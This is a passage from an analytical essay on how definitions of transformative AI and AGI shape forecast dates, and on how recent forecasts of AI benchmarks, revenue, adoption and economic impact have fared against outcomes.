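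A fair comparison would therefore need to measure how much the forecasters improved on a simple guess. They would give a probability for each of a set of precisely worded claims, some about what a technology can do and some about its effects, with the same dates. Let $B$ be the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for a claim that came true and 0 for one that did not. Let $B_0$ be the same figure for a simple method, such as giving every claim the success rate of similar claims in the past. The forecasters' skill is then

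$$S=1-\frac{B}{B_0}.$$

Suppose that half of the capability claims come true, so that a constant guess of 50 per cent gives $B_0=0.25$, and that the forecasters score $B=0.15$. Their skill is 0.4. Suppose also that only a fifth of the claims about effects come true, so that a constant guess of 20 per cent gives $B_0=0.16$, and that the forecasters score 0.144. This looks better than 0.15, because smaller errors are better, but their skill is only 0.1. (All of these numbers are invented.)

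Before anyone knew the outcomes, the organisers would have to choose the claims and agree on how to decide whether the technology had caused an effect. They could compare places that got the technology early with places that got it late, as economists have done for electricity. They would also have to record which warnings people had acted on.

Old collections of forecasts rarely meet even the first of these conditions. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters seldom gave probabilities. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading of old predictions, suggests that futurists judged feasibility much better than social consequences, but it describes this as an impression and calls for a systematic survey. Without one, the better reason to expect social effects to be harder to forecast is that they depend on much more than whether the technology works.

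## What definitions of transformative AI ask a forecaster to predict

People often give dates for "transformative AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as if they were the same event. *Transformative AI* (plex, Yaakov T and Worley) defines AGI by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects on such things as the world economy and state power. But several people who tried to make "transformative" precise enough to forecast did so by describing a capability. A forecast's *resolution criterion*, the observation that would settle whether it came true, is therefore a better guide to its content than its name.

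### Comparisons with the industrial revolution

Holden Karnofsky helped to popularise the term "transformative AI" at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave two definitions. The rough one defines transformative AI by its impact, as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, so whether AI had met it could be judged only in hindsight. The industrial revolution took several generations, and someone living in Britain in 1790 would have had trouble saying whether it had begun.

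Under his more detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

- AI systems are capable of doing, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of its wages.
- AI systems are capable of doing everything human scientists would do to develop some other technology, which later drives a transition on that scale.
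- A technology based on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs is a claim about capability at a given price, and a large enough set of tests could settle it. The condition about weapons and surveillance is a claim about impact. The condition about science combines the two, since nobody could confirm it until the new technology had changed the world.

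Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. He used the detailed one when he forecast at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, so this well-known forecast was largely about capability.

The conditions concern what AI systems "could" do, so systems can meet them without ever doing those things. Karnofsky remarked that AI systems might be able to do research unaided but never do so, because they might work faster alongside people. Similarly, if a company built a system that could do most of the world's jobs at human wages but never used it, the system would meet the condition about jobs even though nobody had lost or gained work.

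*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences what share of the tasks humans are paid to do could feasibly be automated at the time. The median answer was 21.5 per cent. Employers had not handed a fifth of all paid work to AI in 2018, but the question, like Frey and Osborne's, was about feasibility rather than adoption.

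The forecast also depends on the threshold. The same respondents gave an even chance that systems would be able to automate 90 per cent of tasks within 25 years, and 99 per cent within 50.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution. World output grew by about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and about 1 per cent a year after 1850, a tenfold increase. She therefore counted software as transformative if it would raise growth tenfold again, from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30. At 20 per cent, the world economy would double in under four years.

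This resembles an impact definition, but Cotra added the proviso that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so forecasters don't have to predict adoption. World growth of 25 per cent because of AI would show that transformative AI existed, but growth of 3 per cent would not rule it out, because firms might be slow to use the software. No statistical office measures how fast the economy would be growing if they were not.

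Other writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes. Coefficient Giving published *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* mainly to warn readers about this difference in scale. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one area, such as warfare. Transformative AI could change most important parts of life, as electricity did, and a broad rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI could bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so it is roughly what Karnofsky calls transformative. Each level is described by the size of its impact, but AI needs only the *potential* for that impact to qualify. Observing the impact would show that AI had reached the level, but if it didn't occur,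 people could again dispute whether AI had the potential to cause it.

The probability that AI will be transformative can double depending on which past technology its impact must match. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank among past technologies. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance to the level of electricity, 24 per cent to the level of agriculture and 11 per cent to the highest level, that of the rise of humans. Their forecasts therefore imply a 70 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040 if its impact must at least match electricity's, and 35 per cent if it must at least match agriculture's.

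### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by capability, so a system could qualify even if nobody bought it and the economy did not grow. The charter does not specify a test, a judge or a cost limit, so a system that outperformed people but cost ten times their wages might count.

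It also leaves open how to measure "most", so two people could watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether OpenAI had built AGI. The economists Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37 per cent of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of wages. A system that outperformed everyone at remote work but could not do physical work would fall a little short of "most" by wages and well short by jobs.

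Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, has two much more exact questions, both purely about AI capability. In one, forecasters predict when somebody will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), resolve ambiguous sentences, do well at school-leaving mathematics and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under a hundred hours of play. The other question is about the first "general" AI, which must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

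In late October 2026, the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. A year earlier, the median for the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), was June 2033, about two and a half years later than it is now. Forecasters still disagree widely, and the middle half of the current forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

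The middle half of the probability for weakly general AI begins on 23 September 2026, about a month before the forecast was made. Forecasters therefore put roughly a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed, presumably because some of them think a system has met the requirements and nobody has checked.

Precise tests make a forecast easier to score, but the date may then depend on whether any laboratory trains its best model to play an old video game. A trader in another forecasting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against it because of the Atari game and the rule that a single system must pass every test.

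The Forecasting Research Institute chose a definition closer to ordinary work. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same article uses a different standard, beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Because the definition requires commercial availability but no minimum number of buyers, a forecaster must predict capability and the first step towards adoption, but not how widely the system will be used.

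The question counts AGI as existing once more than half of the panel agrees that it does. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Quoting 2050 alone makes AGI sound nearer than the experts think it is. For a forecaster who held both of the experts' median views, the chance by 2050 would be $0.8\times0.5$, or 40 per cent. It would reach 50 per cent only when the conditional forecast reached $0.5/0.8=62.5$ per cent. Since that forecast passes 75 per cent in 2065, the date would be around 2057.

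A forecast of what a panel will think can also differ from a forecast of the event, since a panel can be slow to notice something or refuse to call it by a contested name. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the panel, it reported the answers to a question about the panel's later opinion as if they were plain probabilities of the event, and revised the report after readers objected.

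The panel's experts give AGI a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039 (80 per cent times the 25 per cent they give to that date or earlier). They give a higher chance, 35 per cent, that AI's impact will match or exceed that of agriculture by 2040. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the 35 per cent is an average and the 20 per cent comes from medians. The two forecasts can also be consistent, because AI could have that impact before it meets a demanding standard for AGI. Karnofsky allowed for AI that transforms the world through a few fields, such as scientific research, while remaining worse than people at much else.

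The volunteers on Metaculus expect the reverse. They expect world output to be growing by 7.4 per cent annually five years after AGI, with an interquartile range of 3.4 to 11.6 per cent. Only 35 people had answered, so the figure deserves little weight. On that forecast, though, growth five years after AGI would still be less than half the 20 per cent in Cotra's definition.

### The gap in the AI Impacts surveys

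The most quoted dates in this field come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Taken together, they gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and the same chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116.

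The questions about high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour both carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69-year gap between the two forecasts, 2047 and 2116, is not an adoption lag. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is reached when machines *could be built* to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

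If the definitions are read literally, there should be no gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Full automation could come earlier than high-level machine intelligence if some tasks belong to no occupation, but it could not come later. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know the cause.

The order of the questions is a likely reason that forecasts for full automation differ from forecasts for "every task". Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. They probably still had that occupation in mind when they answered the question about full automation, whereas someone asked only about "every task" has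 no particular task in mind and may picture machines that are very good at nearly everything. The 2018 conference survey suggests that raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks can move a forecast by decades.

Only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who thinks a war or a ban could stop research for a long time should give a later date without that assumption.

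Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a world without jobs. If so, a little of the gap does reflect beliefs about adoption, but it is impossible to tell from the answers how much.

Much smaller changes in wording than this one also move the dates a long way. Given the same event and definition, half of the respondents gave the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave its probability by a stated year. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50 per cent chance within 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and how they combine the curves.

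The gap has appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, put full automation 122 years away. AI Impacts wrote of the 2023 results that the two questions got very different answers "as always". The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The table's dates for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, and those for earlier rounds come from Grace and colleagues.

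| Survey taken | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

According to Portfolio, the survey team still cannot fully explain the gap. It has narrowed by almost half since 2022, but this is hard to interpret as faster adoption of technology across the economy, since neither question is about adoption. The new dates are based on answers from the 1,580 people included in the analysis. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws participants. The answers were also well over a year old when they were published, which is a long time in this field.

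The surveys give two estimates of when something will be feasible, 56 years apart in the latest round, and no estimate of the adoption lag. Anyone who wants the researchers' view of feasibility has to decide which question drew it out better, or treat the gap as a measure of how unsettled that view is. Grace and colleagues found some evidence for the earlier date, though not much, when they asked researchers how far their own areas had come towards human-level performance during their careers. Extending those rates forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93 for full automation. But one area covers much less than every task, so a later date would be reasonable.

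### One future, several dates

Suppose we already knew everything that would happen over the next twenty years. In 2030, AI systems on sale match the best experts at all work that people can do remotely, and cost less. By 2035, a fifth of firms rely on them. By 2045, the world economy is growing by 6 per cent a year instead of 3. Robots remain clumsy throughout. The table applies the definitions to this future.

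| Definition | Kind of claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Capability, on sale at a limited price | 2030, or whenever most of the panel agrees |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Capability, on set tests | By 2030, if someone runs the tests |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Capability | 2030 if remote work counts as "most" work, otherwise not by 2045 |
| Tasks of most jobs, Karnofsky | Capability at human cost | Not by 2045, because too many jobs are physical |
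| General AI, Metaculus | Capability, including a robot | Not by 2045 |
| High-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues | Capability, every task | Not by 2045 |
| Tenfold growth, Cotra | Impact, assuming full use | Perhaps 2030, but unobservable |
| A fifth of firms rely on AI | Adoption | 2035 |
| Like electricity, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Potential impact | 2030 for the potential, 2035 to 2045 for visible change |
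| Like the industrial revolution, Karnofsky | Impact | 2045 at the earliest |

The row about firms is the only adoption forecast, and none of the people or organisations above proposed it. Their definitions cover what a system can do and what it changes, but not its adoption. In this future, adoption takes up most of the fifteen years from 2030 to 2045.

Even 2045 is a generous date for a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Growth of 6 per cent would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 23 years to 12. That would be an enormous change, but it falls well short of Cotra's tenfold increase, so a strict judge would say that transformative AI had not arrived.

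Two forecasters could both foresee all of this correctly and still give different dates. One uses the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and says 2030, while the other uses Karnofsky's comparison, judges it generously and says 2045. A chart of "AI timelines" would show them fifteen years apart, even though they agree about every event. The same can happen in reviews that compare several groups' forecasts, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* does for five kinds of expert, because the groups were often answering different questions.

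It is just as easy to mistake a shared date for agreement. A forecaster who expects expert-level systems in 2043 and an economic boom two years later will also say 2045, but will disagree with the second forecaster about almost everything else, including what governments and firms should be doing in 2035.

Some disagreements about AI concern what it will be able to do, rather than definitions. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to American adults and to staff at Anthropic, where the survey originated. By 2030, 91 per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current job by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own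 work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. That suggests the two groups differ more about AI's future capabilities than about how those capabilities would affect jobs, though the staff of one AI company are hardly typical of optimists in general.

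## How recent AI forecasts have fared at each stage

Most forecasts of transformative AI are for dates years or decades away. Since 2021, however, researchers have also collected forecasts about AI over the next few years, with medians or probabilities, and the dates for many of these have passed. Most are capability forecasts, usually about scores on *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare AI systems.

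### Capability: the forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best score on each of four AI benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best system then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 per cent, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), which was higher than they had expected before 2025.

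The miss was partly bad luck, because Google announced the new record on the day the forecast fell due. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7 per cent and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. But few people had thought such a jump likely even over several years. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, to forecast the score for 2026, and they gave only about a 25 per cent chance to anything above 50.3 per cent.

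Progress on the other benchmarks was uneven. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, the forecasters expected 57.1 per cent and the best system reached 68. Systems improved somewhat faster than forecast at understanding video, but somewhat more slowly at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

After the jump, some forecasters did much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he found that the best MATH score by that date, 69.6 per cent, was near the middle of his predicted range, as was the MMLU result. The volunteers on Metaculus did about as well, but the professionals on the platform he had used in 2021 again gave forecasts for MMLU that were far too low.

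The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The table shows the probability each group gave to four outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

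| What happened | Experts' probability (%) | Superforecasters' probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Best score on MMLU | 25 | 7.2 |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The experts' median date for olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so they were about five and ten years too late.

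These people were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines did. Knowing about AI seems to have helped with the AI questions, whereas Wise found no such advantage for experts in the older predictions he studied. Over all 38 questions that had come due, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

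### Capability: forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some forecasts made around the end of 2024 were much closer to the outcomes. AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). The results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Some benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, during the survey.

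| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

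The one overestimate, a forecast of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, may be explained by faulty problems in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of those audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a system that solved every problem properly might have scored only about 84 per cent, and the forecast was probably out of reach. Epoch AI had earlier doubted this explanation because analysts had put the share of faulty problems at only 5 to 10 per cent.

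AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 2047. But respondents who expected it later predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it sooner.

The same people were less accurate about how dangerous AI systems would become. OpenAI graded its models by how much they could add to certain risks, and respondents gave the chance that each grade would rise during 2025. Their medians were 60 per cent for cyberattacks, 65 per cent for acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. The average squared error of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to show much, though,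 and the grades depend on OpenAI's judgement as well as on its models.

The expert panel that gave 2050 as its median date for AGI has more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent almost at once, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

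A reader of that article objected that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The objection is reasonable, but a system with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more of 15 problems only about 5 per cent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2's result, unless many systems attempted the problems.

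The panel also forecast how long a software task AI could handle. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any system could complete 80 per cent of the time took 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that more than seven months of 2026 were left.

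The survey closed three days later, so most respondents probably answered without knowing this. Their longer-range forecasts also look slow now. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. If task length doubled only once every three years from May 2026, it would still reach eight hours by the middle of 2030.

AI may have caught up with forecasters sooner than they expected. In results published in February 2026, the panel's median superforecaster thought AI would beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events. That summer, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters but were not clearly better. The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters'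 predictions, disputes the institute's account of the February results in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

AI progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over the work of AI research and far surpasses people during 2027. The project later estimated, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, it had expected a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5 per cent.

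In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent and used 75 as its working figure. This doesn't show that AI had sped up, because the forecasters had also dropped their old predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, which had overestimated progress by a wide margin. The result also depends heavily on the choice of average. The 65 per cent comes from averaging over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. If each prediction counts equally, the pace for 2025 was already 75 per cent by the mean and 84 per cent by the median.

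They were grading their own work. The annual State of AI Report also grades its own forecasts, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 made from 2018 to 2025. The share of full hits, 48 per cent, is close to the 45 per cent that Albright found for *The Year 2000*, although the State of AI forecasts looked only a year ahead.

### AI in the Japanese surveys

Japan's Delphi surveys show which topics a much broader group of experts thought worth asking about before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched all the surveys since 1971 for topics that mention AI and found none from before 1987.

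| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that mention AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The organisers choose each survey's topics a few years before publishing it, so the number of AI topics lags behind the AI booms of the 1980s and 2010s. That number fell to zero shortly before the advances in neural networks that led to today's systems.

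Some early topics describe things chatbots now do. The 1987 survey included a workstation that would stand in for a secretary and a home AI that would advise parents and children. The 2015 survey included an AI that could follow a conversation and join in, and one that could teach foreign languages. Respondents rated the importance of these two at 72 and 63 respectively, compared with 83 for a portable AI the size of a lunch box. A general-purpose AI better than specialists first appeared as a topic in 2025.

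Kishimoto and Tomizawa compared the number and importance of topics but did not check predicted dates against outcomes, so these figures measure attention rather than accuracy. Their search also misses any topic that describes an AI system without calling it AI, as one on automatic translation might.

### Adoption: revenue, users and firms

Most adoption forecasts whose target dates have passed were about revenue, and those were too low. Companies report *annualised* revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

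| Forecast | When made | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, end of 2025 (AI Digest's respondents) | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company, 2026 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | $55 billion | $65 billion by the end of July (Anthropic, reported) |

AI Digest's respondents forecast revenue of $16 billion, which was too low by a factor of 1.9. About half of the error came from a starting figure that was too low. The survey gave them a total of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The other half came from underestimating growth. Their forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the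 correct one.

Some forecasters who overestimated AI's technical progress still underestimated its revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI in terms of economic growth, came third among AI Digest's 421 forecasters. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Revenue then grew even faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It suggests that coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, may have become good enough in late 2025 to cause a sudden rise in demand. The totals need some caution because the two companies count sales made through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts everything the customer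 pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. Growth may have slowed within the year, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again.

The number of people using AI has also risen quickly. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI in any part of their business rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. In mid-2025, about 9 per cent had said yes to an older version of the question, which covered only AI used in producing goods or services. Most of the jump from 9 to 18 per cent comes from the new wording.

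These figures are compatible because AI companies' revenue from firms depends on how much each firm spends as well as how many firms pay. Between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, the share of American firms using AI grew 1.2-fold, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew 3.5-fold. If all of that revenue had come from these firms, their average spending would have risen 2.9-fold. Much of it came from consumers and other countries, so the actual increase is unknown, but a modest number of heavy users can raise revenue a great deal. A software company with thousands of programmers may spend millions on coding agents, but the Census Bureau counts it as one firm, just as it counts a plumber who uses a chatbot to write invoices.

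Consumers can start using a chatbot in a minute, and they bear the consequences of its mistakes. A firm that wants to rely on AI has to give the AI access to company records, check its work and decide who is responsible for errors. Many firms therefore use AI without relying on it.

A better measure of reliance is the share of work done with AI's help. According to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from 4.1 per cent at the time of the survey. It is too early to judge that forecast.

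### Impact: few forecasts to score

AI Digest's survey included one forecast about a social effect: the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2 per cent, and the outcome was about 0.6 per cent, up from about 0.4 per cent a year earlier. In its August grading, the AI Futures Project also called public attention its biggest error, though it wondered whether it had chosen the right measure. People can worry a good deal about AI and still think that prices or immigration matter more.

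*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 trial by METR, tested another impact forecast directly. In it, 16 programmers carried out 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on about half the tasks, chosen at random. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and economists and machine-learning researchers expected a cut of nearly 40 per cent. Instead, the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The tools have improved since then, and a later METR study found that AI made programmers 4 to 20 per cent faster. METR thinks this is an underestimate, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

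Other studies have found larger gains on particular tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists gains of 14 to 15 per cent in customer support, 26 per cent in software development and 50 per cent in marketing output, and smaller gains in work that needs deeper reasoning.

Gains on tasks do not carry over fully to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Unimproved steps such as testing and deciding what to build could explain this. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release, the earlier formula for bottlenecks gives

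$$G=\frac{1}{0.64+0.36/2.8}\approx1.3,$$

which matches the rise in releases. On those numbers, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. The 36 per cent is merely the value that fits, though, and more activity isn't quite the same as faster work.

Company earnings show still less change. In August 2026, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 37 per cent of firms saw any effect of AI on their earnings, little changed from 39 per cent in its 2025 survey. Between the two surveys, the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent. The earnings figure counts only whether firms reported an effect, so the effect may have grown at firms that already had one. The gains could also be delayed, as the productivity J-curve predicts, or many of these projects may not be worth much.

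The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not displaced workers widely, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The share of new hires with up to a year's experience also fell at the top 15 technology companies, from 15 per cent in 2023 to about 7 per cent by late 2025.

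Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel blame AI for the weak hiring of beginners, while others blame the wider economy. The median expert expects the share to stay close to 7 per cent until 2040. If it does, the forecast will have been right about hiring, but that will not show whether AI was responsible.

### The direction of the errors

Forecasters in the older collections, such as *The Year 2000*, were mostly too optimistic about what engineers could build. Since 2021, several panels of experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, giving low probabilities or late dates to benchmark scores that systems soon reached. Neither record fits the claim that forecasters judge feasibility well.

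However, a benchmark measures an unusually narrow kind of capability. A system can fail one problem in five and still score 80 per cent, and its errors harm nobody. Forecasts about driverless cars and radiology were too early because those jobs require a system to be reliable in nearly every case it meets. It would therefore be a mistake to move every AI forecast earlier just because the forecasts for MATH were too late.

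The benchmark results are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. One advance can raise scores on many tests at once, so four misses in the same direction may reflect one mistake about language models. Researchers tend to choose benchmarks that look hard but within reach, and may ask for fewer forecasts where AI is making little progress.

A good short-range record also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their views about the risks to humanity by 2100. Its next set includes questions that resolve in 2030 about the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services.

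## Whether AI will spread as earlier technologies did

Few forecasts of AI's effects can be checked yet, so people who disagree about how soon they will arrive mostly argue from older technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades.

They don't expect AI to stop improving. That September, they wrote in a guide to the essay, published in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They were puzzled when OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 won them new supporters, because their claim is about the adoption lag and the effect lag, and a weak model is little evidence about either.

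Put as a list, their argument has four premises:

1. Methods, products, adoption and reorganisation are separate steps, and each has its own speed limit.
2. Adoption and reorganisation go no faster than people and institutions can change.
3. These steps are slowest where mistakes are dangerous.
4. Earlier technologies of this importance took decades to have their full effect, and AI is like them in this respect.

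### Separate steps

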